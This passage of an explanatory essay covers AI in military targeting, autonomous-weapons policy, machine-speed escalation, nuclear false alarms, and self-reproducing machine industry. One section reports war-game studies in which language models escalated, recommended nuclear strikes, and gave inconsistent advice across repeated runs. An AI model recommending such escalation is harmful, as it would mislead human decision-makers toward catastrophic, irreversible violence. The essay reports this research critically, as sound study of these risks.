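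A more accurate system can still kill more people by mistake if it makes attacks easier. A staff that plans 100 strikes and gets 2% wrong makes two mistakes. If software halves the error rate but allows 1,000 strikes, the staff makes ten. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that commanders use these systems mainly to produce as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory." The software does not help them decide whether another thousand strikes would bring the war closer to an end, and in Iran the additional strikes apparently did not do so.

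### American rules and the Geneva talks

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but the directive does not require a human in the loop. It requires testing, a legal review and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that approval in cases of urgent military need.

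Human-supervised defensive systems that protect bases or vehicles from sudden or massed attacks don't need the senior approval. The exemption probably covers a system like Patriot in automatic mode, the kind of weapon that has already killed allied pilots. There is a reasonable argument for the exemption, since operators of these weapons have the least time to ask permission.

Maven, as described, is not an autonomous weapon under the definition, because it proposes targets and people decide whether to attack them. This is true even if an officer approves its proposals at a glance. The Pentagon's general principles for AI still apply to it. Under these principles, systems should be traceable, reliable and governable, and personnel should exercise appropriate judgement, but there is no minimum time for a review and no requirement for a second source of information.

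The United States is now moving to adopt military AI faster. Schuler reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy for an "AI-first" force that would use AI from planning campaigns to executing strikes. Some senior officers have been more cautious. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) names among them Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, where the analyst in the Chinese ship incident worked.

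On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to "scale autonomous and robotic capabilities" across the armed forces. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) relays a report that the command will change how the Pentagon buys, tests and deploys drones, and that the Pentagon has requested $74 billion for drones and defences against them, about triple its earlier spending. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) says it would be the military's twelfth combatant command. Putting testing and expansion under one command could help units share what they learn about failures, but it could also leave testers working for an officer responsible for fielding more of the systems they test.

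Governments have made little progress on international rules for autonomous weapons. They have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement.

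Decisions under the convention need consensus, so one government can block them. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia held up the agenda on the first day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate." The conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument," but did not settle its content or whether it would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia.

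A binding treaty might not have covered Maven or Lavender. The talks have concentrated on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, whereas people carry out the attacks when either of these systems is used. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots also wants attention paid to the use of AI earlier in the targeting process, where most of the errors described here arose.

Supporters could take the negotiations elsewhere. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 to 3. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines left the consensus process and, in 1997, agreed their own treaty. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to withdraw from the treaty because they thought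 they might need the mines.

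## Machine-speed escalation and nuclear warning

An army can usually stop its own machines once it notices a mistake. If two hostile forces both automate, each side's machines also react to the other's, and nobody controls the whole exchange. The fighting could escalate before a person on either side has assessed the first event.

### The flash war argument

Paul Scharre, the former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official who wrote *Army of None*, calls machine-speed escalation a "flash war," after the flash crash of 2010. Suppose two navies patrol a strait with armed robot boats. Neither has ordered its boats to start a war, but both have programmed them to answer any attack with 20% more force, to deter further attacks. A faulty sensor then makes one boat fire a shot. If each reply takes two seconds, the twentieth comes 40 seconds after the first shot and is about 38 times as strong. An officer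 who needs five minutes to discover the faulty sensor will find it when the battle is already under way.

Whether the attacks spiral depends on both navies' response rules. If one navy answers each attack at 1.5 times its strength and the other at 0.6 times, the fighting shrinks by a tenth with every full exchange, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. One restrained side can therefore end the spiral if it is willing to hit back less hard than it was hit. But navies keep such rules secret, so neither can do this calculation in advance or test its software against the real opponent.

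Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the pressure to keep up drives militaries to go faster. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, quoted former US deputy defense secretary Robert Work, who asked how the United States would respond to competitors whose machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

Market crashes resemble the escalation spiral, but the remedies for them would transfer poorly to war. Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no equivalent of the automatic trading halts that protect share prices. A navy that pauses alone may lose its boats, and a sinking can't be reversed the way exchanges cancelled the worst trades of the 2010 flash crash.

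The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law nonetheless urges military leaders to learn from financial regulators. Each side could at least limit itself. For example, a navy could require an officer's approval for any reply more than five times as strong as the first shot, which would stop the ninth reply, after 18 seconds. Enemies can also agree on rules in peacetime, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972 for ships and aircraft operating close together.

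The comparison probably exaggerates the speed of most wars. Shares trade in microseconds, but ships and aircraft need minutes or hours to reach a fight, which gives people time to intervene unless many other forces are also operating automatically. No flash war is known to have happened, so the case for expecting one rests on analogy and on accidents with single systems. There is a longer record for nuclear warning, which has depended on computers for decades.

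### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. The screens were part of a network run by NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated a large Soviet attack. The tape may be a simplification, since US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) mention only "simulated data" entered by accident in their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

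PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that launch crews received preliminary warnings and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, but neither the satellites nor the radars showed an attack. Officers were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm.

A different fault caused the next serious alarm, on 3 June 1980. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs the night in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023):

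- **2:25 a.m.** A display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, shows two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later 200.
- **2:27.** The duty officer sends crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
- **2:28.** NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything.
- **2:31.** The bomber command's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles.
- **2:37.** A display at the Pentagon shows 200 submarine-launched missiles.
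- **2:49.** The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference that brings in more senior officers.
- **2:51.** A flying command post takes off in the Pacific.
- **2:58.** Strategic Air Command ends its alert.

The alarm lasted 33 minutes, slightly longer than a land-based missile would have taken to arrive.

A chip that cost less than 50 cents caused the false warning. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some zeros to 2s, and NORAD could not see what it was sending. Three days later, NORAD ran the equipment the same way to find the fault. The false warning recurred, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

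One of these alarms reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, in the middle of the night. He was about to call Carter when he learned it was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates the incident to November 1979, while other accounts put it in June 1980.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the data to be false. Within minutes, officers had noticed that the sensors showed nothing, that the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and that different command posts were seeing different numbers. Podvig is more critical. He finds no good reason for calling the senior conference once everybody thought the data were wrong, and he concludes that a human in the loop doesn't guarantee much if checklists keep running anyway.

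Both are partly right. The officers judged well, but their procedures still put crews in bombers and an aircraft in the air. Those steps could be reversed, but they would have been more dangerous if Soviet machines had been ready to react automatically.

The 1980 fault was also easy to recognise because the numbers were absurd. Podvig asks readers to imagine that a sophisticated AI system's assessment had appeared instead of those numbers. If NORAD didn't know how the system had reached its assessment, a call to NORAD might not settle whether the warning was real.

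### Petrov's decision

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet satellite warning centre near Moscow when the system signalled the launch of one American missile and then four more. Petrov reported the warnings as a false alarm. He distrusted the new system, ground radars had not confirmed a launch, and he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket launches.

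Petrov told the BBC thirty years later that he had never been certain the alarm was false. He thought that his colleagues, who were career soldiers without his civilian education, would have reported an attack. He could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation, so nobody can say that a different report would have led to war. But the alarm came less than four weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner, when Moscow had much more reason to expect an attack than Washington had in 1979.

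### How likely an alarm is to be real

Petrov's scepticism was sound because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a real attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, the sensors catch 99% of attacks, and there is one false alarm a year. Real alarms then occur at a rate of 0.000099 a year, so the chance that any given alarm is real is

0.000099 / (0.000099 + 1) ≈ 1 in 10,100

A machine that retaliated after every alarm would launch by mistake about once a year, and almost never in response to a real attack. Sensors that caught every attack would hardly change this. Even if false alarms came only once a century, an alarm would have about a 1% chance of being real.

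The result depends on what counts as an alarm. Hart and Goldwater report that in 1979 American officers held 78 conferences about detections of possible threats to North America. If each conference counted as an alarm, the chance would fall to about 1 in 790,000.

The yearly chance of attack is an assumption, and it would rise in a crisis. If leaders think there is a 1% chance of an attack this week, and false alarms still come about once a year, an alarm has about a 34% chance of being real. The most forces are also moving during a crisis, which creates the most opportunities for sensor errors.

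A second kind of sensor makes warnings much more reliable. American satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, while radars track the missile itself. If each system caught 99% of attacks and gave one independent ten-minute false alarm a year, both would give false alarms at the same time only about once in 26,000 years. A double alarm would then have a 72% chance of being real, but retaliating would still carry a 28% chance of striking a country that had not attacked.

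The errors of 1979 and 1980 arose in the computers and communications equipment that handled the sensor data, not in the sensors themselves. A single fault there could produce false reports that seemed to come from both a satellite and a radar. Officers identified the errors by checking the sensor data directly. An AI system that combined all the data into a single estimate could remove that check unless officers could still view the sensor data separately.

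### Perimeter

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, called "Dead Hand" in the West, is the closest any country is known to have come to automatic retaliation. Most public knowledge of it comes from people who worked on it, especially the retired colonel Valery Yarynich, and from David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009).

By their account, Perimeter entered service in 1985. Its core was a set of command rockets that would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the nuclear missiles if ordinary communications failed. Leaders had to activate the system in a crisis. It then used sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and checked whether it could still reach the high command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the command, the power to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.

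People apparently kept the final decision. Hoffman reports that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter and that the leadership rejected it. The command rockets are the best-established part of the system, since the Soviet military tested them in flight. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, told a newspaper that Perimeter was still on duty, but outsiders know little about how automated today's version is.

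Yarynich defended Perimeter as a safeguard. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow a real attack can wait out an alarm instead of launching at once. The system also required actual explosions, so a faulty chip in a warning display could hardly have triggered it. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on leaders remembering it while a screen shows 2,020 missiles. Officers cut off in a bunker would also have had little means of checking the sensor readings.

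Because Perimeter was secret, it could not deter an enemy who did not know it existed. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work suggesting that automation may make a nuclear threat more credible because it reduces human control. That would give a government a reason to automate retaliation and announce that it had done so.

### War games played by language models

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos. But he added that language models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. Several researchers have therefore tested what such models recommend in a crisis.

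In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five language models by having copies of each run eight invented countries for 14 turns. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first and tended to build up their armed forces. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so rarely, and a version of GPT-4 without safety training did so often.

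Payne's own games used newer models and longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline, so a test without deadlines would have made it look much safer than it was.

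The game's rules contributed a good deal to the 95% figure. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side with enough territory won. Any nuclear-level action also had a 5–15% chance of an accident that raised it one to three rungs on the escalation ladder, and accidents never lowered an action. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 such accidents and criticizes Payne's totals for including them. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because an accident had raised GPT-5.2's choice to that level.

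Two studies from August 2026 asked models for single decisions instead. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) had nine models advise an invented country on whether to strike an enemy that could not retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory, and the prompt never mentioned civilians. Five models recommended launching in most or all runs in every condition. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 93% of runs in English but 17% in Japanese. In a separate test with an English prompt, telling it to reason in Japanese instead of English cut the rate from 93% to 37%.

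*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but chose to threaten their use in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

| Study | Set-up | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 5 models, 150 simulations | GPT-4 and Claude 2: none. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2: 0.1–0.2% of actions. Untrained GPT-4: about 7% |
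| Payne | 3 models, 21 games | Tactical use in 95% of games |
| Touchent | 9 models, one decision, no retaliation possible | 0% to 100% of runs, depending on model, scenario and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 models, about 380,000 answers across four kinds of scenario | Under 2% of crisis answers |

These rates aren't directly comparable. Payne's games had about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If every decision independently had a 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. Counting by game instead of by answer therefore explains some of the gap, and the games' rules probably explain much of the rest.

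Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue against treating war games between models as evidence about human wars. In their view, war games are useful because they show how people judge under pressure, whereas games between models show only how models behave. They suspect that models escalate because they learn from a literature full of threats and deterrence, and from governments that publicly overstate their readiness to use nuclear weapons, while officials' private doubts seldom reach the training data.

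The models also decided alone and from short texts. In the single-decision tests, they could not request more information or call the other side. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the models' answers. The rates therefore don't predict what a president advised by a model would do. Developers have also released newer models since the tests.

Inconsistent answers matter more for real command. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times and got the same answer each time for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of the crisis prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer would probably ask once and never learn that asking again might have produced different advice.

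### Promises of human control

President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). This was the first such statement by the two countries, according to a White House briefing. The statement is one sentence in a meeting summary, and it neither defines human control nor provides a way for either country to check the other's software.

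A US defence law passed the following month made it policy to require human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, which the United States and Russia voted against. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states that have promised human control in some form, all except Israel and North Korea.

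Keating suggests that people who ask for a human in the loop are picturing somebody like Petrov. But Petrov's job was to assess warnings, several steps before any decision to launch, so a promise to keep a human in that decision alone would not protect a job like his. The American position is broader. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reports that it calls for a human in the loop for "informing" nuclear decisions as well as executing them. Even so, that person may only relay a machine's conclusion, much as the analyst did in the Chinese ship incident.

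Software could also narrow the options a president sees. If it drafted twenty responses to an alarm and showed only the three it rated highest, all of them strikes, the president could choose freely among those three but would never see the option of waiting for the radars. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, models picked it in 19% of crisis answers, often to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them, which the fixed list had not allowed.

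The commitments don't protect a leader's time either. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that leaders often need to slow a crisis down so that tempers can cool. If missiles take 30 minutes to arrive and staff need 20 to confirm the attack and prepare options, the president has 10 minutes to decide. AI that halved the staff's time would give the president 20, which would improve safety. But commanders who feared losing their missiles on the ground might ask the president to decide earlier instead of using the extra time.

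After June 1980, Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor readings, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. Governments could similarly promise that nobody will act on an AI's warning until a person has checked it against sensor data the AI has not processed. The sentence agreed in Lima does not require such a check.

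## Machines that build more machines

A Patriot battery, a data centre and the pumps at a waterworks all wear out, and people make the replacements. Butler noticed in 1863 that machines need people to build and mend them. As long as this is true, people and machines depend on each other. If miners, drivers and factory workers stop work for long enough, the machines stop too. If machines could maintain and expand the industrial base by themselves, human labour would no longer limit how many machines there are. Workers would then lose an important source of bargaining power, and perhaps some political influence.

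Machines would not need superhuman intelligence to build more machines. Bacteria reproduce with no intelligence, and people of ordinary ability run the world's mines and factories. Machines would still need to match those people at a huge range of physical jobs, which is difficult. They would not need goals of their own, since a company or government could own and direct the whole system.

### Von Neumann's constructor

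An old objection holds that no machine can copy itself. It would need a complete plan of itself, and because the plan is part of the machine, it would have to contain a plan of the plan, and so on forever. The mathematician John von Neumann found a way round this in lectures of the late 1940s, published after his death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts, with a stored description and three working units:

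- A constructor, A, builds any machine from a coded description, using up the description as it goes.
- A copier, B, duplicates a description without interpreting it.
- A controller, C, makes the other two take turns.

The copier turns a description of some machine X into two copies. The constructor follows one as instructions for building X, using it up in the process. The controller then attaches the remaining copy to X and releases both. If X is itself a constructor, copier and controller combined, the result is a second such machine carrying its own description, and it can reproduce in turn. The description doesn't have to describe itself, which would lead to an infinite regress, because the copier duplicates it without interpreting it.

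This version leaves the parent without a description, so only the newest machine can reproduce. Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures, noted that if the copier makes three copies of the description instead of two, both the parent and the new machine can reproduce, so the number of machines able to reproduce can grow.

Von Neumann also showed that his self-reproducing machine could make other things. If its description includes another product, each round yields a new machine and that product. A random error in the product's description changes the product, and later generations inherit the change, while an error in the machine's own description usually makes the offspring sterile. He thought that machines below some minimum complexity could build only machines simpler than themselves. He had no good estimate of the minimum, but guessed that it was in the millions of parts.

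The scheme proves that self-reproduction involves no contradiction, but not that anyone could build such a machine. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the subject, points out that von Neumann's design did not provide for fuel, energy or self-repair. Von Neumann admitted that by taking the parts for granted he had thrown away half of the problem, and that "it may be the more important half." Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, give the extreme example of a robot that "reproduces" easily because it only has to insert a fuse into another robot, after somebody else has done nearly all the work of building it.

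### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a team in a NASA-sponsored study at the University of Santa Clara designed a factory that would grow on the Moon from a 100-ton "seed" (Freitas and Zachary, 1981). Some robots would use focused sunlight to melt lunar soil into a basalt floor, and others would dig up more soil for a chemical plant to separate into useful elements. Other machines would cast and cut parts, assemble them and add them to the factory, which would have a roof of solar cells. The seed would cover a circle about 120 metres across and take a year to unpack. After that, it would make 100 tons of its own components each year.

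The team chose 100 tons and one year as trial values, then checked that rough estimates of mass and power were compatible with them. They found no obvious obstacle, but this is no real evidence that a factory could copy itself in a year.

The growth figures also depend on how the factories cooperate. If each one builds its own copy, their number doubles every year after the first, reaching 512 after ten years. Together they then produce 51,200 tons a year, rising to about 13 million after 18 years. Freitas and Zachary preferred a faster scheme in which all the factories cooperate perfectly to build the next one. One factory builds a second in a year, the two build a third in six months, the three build a fourth in four months, and so on. This gives about a million tons a year after ten years and about 4 billion after 18, roughly 300 times the output without cooperation. They compared the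 18-year figure to the annual industrial output of all humanity.

The team also studied closure, the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a self-reproducing factory can supply. Freitas and Zachary include information as well, so a factory that people control from Earth lacks full closure even if it makes all its own parts. Full closure also requires making enough of each part, fast enough. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had estimated that 90% to 96% closure was attainable. People would ship the rest from Earth as "vitamin parts," which weigh little but are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

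A lunar factory would have to process much more soil to reach full closure in materials than to reach 90%. Freitas and Zachary calculated that between 2 and 14 tons of soil for each ton of new machinery would be enough for more than 90% closure. Full closure would take 45 tons for their own design, which used only 18 chemical elements, but 2,984 tons for machinery with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry. A designer can therefore raise closure by using fewer materials and more common ones, though this would probably reduce performance.

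A later proposal, *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, starts with machines that people operate remotely and that cannot fully copy themselves, then works towards full closure over about 20 years. As little as 12 tonnes of landed equipment would grow to 156 tonnes with 60 humanoid robots, or up to 40,000 tonnes if growth were faster.

Freitas and Zachary observe that full closure already exists on Earth. The world's industries together make all the machines they use, but they do it with billions of people. Nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be, or whether it could work without people.

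### Twenty doublings and the last 4%

Growing from 10,000 robots to 8 billion, about one for each person alive, takes slightly fewer than 20 doublings. If their number doubled every year, there would be only about 10 million after ten years, or one for every 800 people, and roughly half of the 8 billion would be built in the final year. A plant that made a constant 10,000 robots a year would take 800,000 years to build 8 billion.

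A factory can keep doubling only if its supply of every input doubles too. A factory with 96% closure, meaning it can make 96% of its own parts by mass, still needs to import 40 tonnes for each 1,000 tonnes it adds. If it starts at 1,000 tonnes and could otherwise double every year, but its suppliers can sell it only 400 tonnes of parts a year, it can add at most 10,000 tonnes a year.

| Year | Size with unlimited imports (tonnes) | Size with 400 tonnes of imports a year (tonnes) |
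|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| 5 | 32,000 | 26,000 |
| 10 | 1 million | 76,000 |
| 20 | 1 billion | 176,000 |

The limit makes no difference for the first four years. After that, the factory adds 10,000 tonnes every year, so its growth is linear rather than exponential. Raising closure to 99% would increase this to 40,000 tonnes a year, but growth would still be linear. To keep doubling, the factory needs either complete closure or suppliers who also double their output.

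The table also leaves out wear. If machines last ten years and their replacements need the same 4% of imported parts, a factory of 100,000 tonnes uses all 400 tonnes just to replace what wears out, and stops growing. A stockpile of 400 tonnes would last only about three and a half years, because the factory needs 40 tonnes in its first year and its needs double every year.

People who make the last 4% can therefore slow the expansion, and eventually shrink the factory, by refusing to sell. This gives them leverage even if machines do the other 96% of the work. But that leverage belongs to whoever controls those parts, possibly a few companies or a single government, while most other workers have lost theirs.

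### Why chips, bearings and motors are hard to replace

Computer chips are probably the hardest parts to bring inside a self-reproducing factory. A chip weighs a few grams, but a leading-edge chip plant costs something like $20 billion. The most advanced plants print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML buys its mirrors from Zeiss and its lasers from Trumpf, which have specialised suppliers of their own. Freitas and Zachary warned more generally that a machine that fills one gap in closure may need parts that open several more.

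Simple chips are less of a problem. The world makes more than a billion smartphones a year, so the existing industry could perhaps supply a phone-class processor for each of 8 billion robots within a decade. But people would still run that industry, and a robot may need a far more powerful chip than a phone does.

Motors are a problem because robots need so many. In *BotQ*, Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, describes its plans for a supply chain able to deliver 100,000 robots, or 3 million actuators, the motorised joints that move a robot. At 30 actuators per robot, 8 billion robots would need 240 billion. Figure found no established supply chain for humanoids and had to design almost everything itself, including the motors. Compact, powerful motors usually contain rare-earth magnets, most of which come from China. When China restricted exports of these magnets in April 2025,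 Elon Musk told investors that this had affected Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus.

Each joint also needs bearings, made from very hard steel to very fine tolerances. The Second World War showed how hard it can be to stop an industry by cutting off its bearings. In 1943 American bombers attacked Schweinfurt, where much of Germany's ball-bearing industry was concentrated, and lost 60 aircraft in the October raid alone. The US Strategic Bombing Survey later found no evidence that the attacks had measurably affected essential war production. German firms had stocks, moved their machines elsewhere and redesigned equipment to use fewer or simpler bearings. A self-reproducing industry with capable engineers, human or artificial, might get round a shortage in the same way. Chips would be harder to do without, since the machines need them for control.

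Faster production can make it harder for a factory to make all of its own parts and tools. The robot maker Figure replaced slow machining with moulding and stamping, and some parts that used to take over a week now take less than 20 seconds. But the new method needs complex steel moulds, and a factory that copied itself would have to make those as well.

### Gray goo

Microscopic replicators pose a different danger, because they could in principle copy themselves from ordinary matter, without mines or factories. Eric Drexler, an engineer who popularised the idea of building things molecule by molecule, calculated how fast they could multiply in *Engines of Creation* (1986). If a replicator and all its copies each made another copy every 1,000 seconds, there would be more than 68 billion after ten hours. In under two days they would outweigh the Earth, he wrote, if they had not run out of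 chemicals long before. "Gray goo" is the name for replicators that escape and consume the living world.

Robert Freitas, who had worked on the lunar factory, calculated in 2000 how fast this could happen. He treated heat as the main limit and assumed that replicators would release about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of living matter they converted. At that rate, replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need some 20 months to consume everything. He thought people would notice that much warming.

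A rough calculation supports Freitas. If all living things weigh about a trillion tonnes, converting them would release 10²³ joules. Spread over 20 months and the whole surface of the Earth, that is about 3.7 watts per square metre, similar to the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. If the replicators did it in two days, they would release more than four times as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in that time. They would be impossible to miss, but detecting them would not by itself stop them, so Freitas also recommended preparing defences.

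In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that useful manufacturing does not require free-living replicators. A desktop factory could make many products, including parts for another factory, but it would be fixed in place and depend on purified chemicals and outside instructions, so it could no more run wild than a printer could. An engineer would have to work hard to make it survive in the open, and would gain nothing commercially. This is a good reason to think gray goo is unlikely to arise by accident, but somebody might still build it as a weapon, and Phoenix and Drexler worried more about deliberate misuse.

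Nobody has built an artificial replicator of this kind, so the danger is much more speculative than dependence on ordinary industry. *Toward deep automation*, an essay from Drexler's newsletter, makes a similar point about large machines. AI could transform manufacturing and make it cheaper, but machines that make machines need not be humanoid robots building more of themselves. A network of specialised equipment could make most of its own parts even if no single machine could copy itself, and it would remove the need for human workers just as well.

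### How much robots did in robot factories by late 2026

Robots have helped to make robots for decades. Freitas and Zachary report that the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC planned to open a plant in late 1980 in which robots would make other robots "virtually without human intervention." The company expected 100 supervisory staff to produce $70 million worth of equipment in the first year. The automation saved a great deal of factory labour but did not lead to runaway growth, because people elsewhere still made most of what went into the robots, and the company could sell only as many as customers wanted.

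The Chinese company UBTECH began production on 12 September 2026 at a plant in Liuzhou that can make 10,000 industrial humanoid robots a year. The company says the plant fully realises a model of robots building robots, according to *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026). UBTECH's own humanoids unload, stack, load and move materials. For final assembly, the plant uses robotic arms, driverless vehicles, lifting aids and rotating worktables. The humanoids work alongside human staff, according to *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (Gasgoo, 2026).

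UBTECH didn't say how much of the work the robots do. Even if they do much of the work inside the plant, they might do only a small share of the total. If the final factory accounts for a tenth of all the labour that goes into a robot, from mining onwards, and robots do half of that, they do 5% of the total. A humanoid that unloads boxes of finished parts is more like the robot with the fuse than like von Neumann's constructor.

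The plant's capacity may also exceed demand. At one robot every ten minutes, it could make 10,000 in about 1,670 hours, or roughly a year of single shifts. UBTECH sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026, but according to Gasgoo only 921 of them were full-size.

Figure announced in 2025 that its humanoids would help build other humanoids that year. Its early plans for automation were modest and included one machine to grease gearboxes and another to test battery cells. In April 2026 Figure reported that it had delivered more than 350 of its third-generation robots and could make one an hour. It listed research, data collection, trials of housework and commercial projects as uses for the robots, but not work on its own assembly line. The company had to qualify hundreds of suppliers, and up to a fifth of the finished robots failed their first tests.

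Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* that Figure had built its 1,000th robot of this model by early November, at a cost 90% below that of the previous model. If it had only just reached that number, it had been making three or four a day since April, well below the 24 a day possible at its rate of one an hour. A demonstrated production rate is therefore a poor guide to actual output.

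Ordinary industrial robots are far more numerous than humanoids. Kanchwala cites official figures showing that China made 635,056 of them in the first seven months of 2026, 28.5% more than a year earlier. At that growth rate, production doubles about every 2.8 years, so 20 doublings would take about 55 years. Humanoid sales are growing much faster, but from a small base, and growth rates usually fall as an industry grows. Experts in The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) also warn that humanoids may not deliver the efficiency gains their supporters claim.

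### The industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, makes the best-known case for much faster growth. They expect three stages. First, AI directs human workers and makes them far more productive, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories, doubling about once a year with existing physical technology. Finally, very small machines that build with atomic precision might double within days or weeks. In a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also discuss natural resource limits and whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world.

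The one-year estimate assumes that AI can already do all the thinking that industry requires and that robots can do all the physical work. Such AI may or may not be superintelligent, depending on how capable it is. No system had shown the required range of physical skill by late 2026. People also keep considerable leverage during the first stage, because AI that directs human workers still depends on them coming to work.

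Doubling in one year is fast by ordinary economic standards. In a rich country, buildings, machines and other fixed capital are worth roughly three years of output, so doubling them would take about three years even if people consumed nothing. Robot factories might double faster because they could run day and night and would not need houses or schools. The estimate is not absurd, but it requires industry to produce several times as much per unit of capital as the economy does now.

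Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate because costs tend to fall each time an industry doubles the total number of units it has ever made. Small differences in this effect can greatly change how long growth takes. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, 20 doublings take about five years. If every doubling takes a year, they take 20 years. If shortages make each doubling take 10% longer than the last, they take about 57 years.

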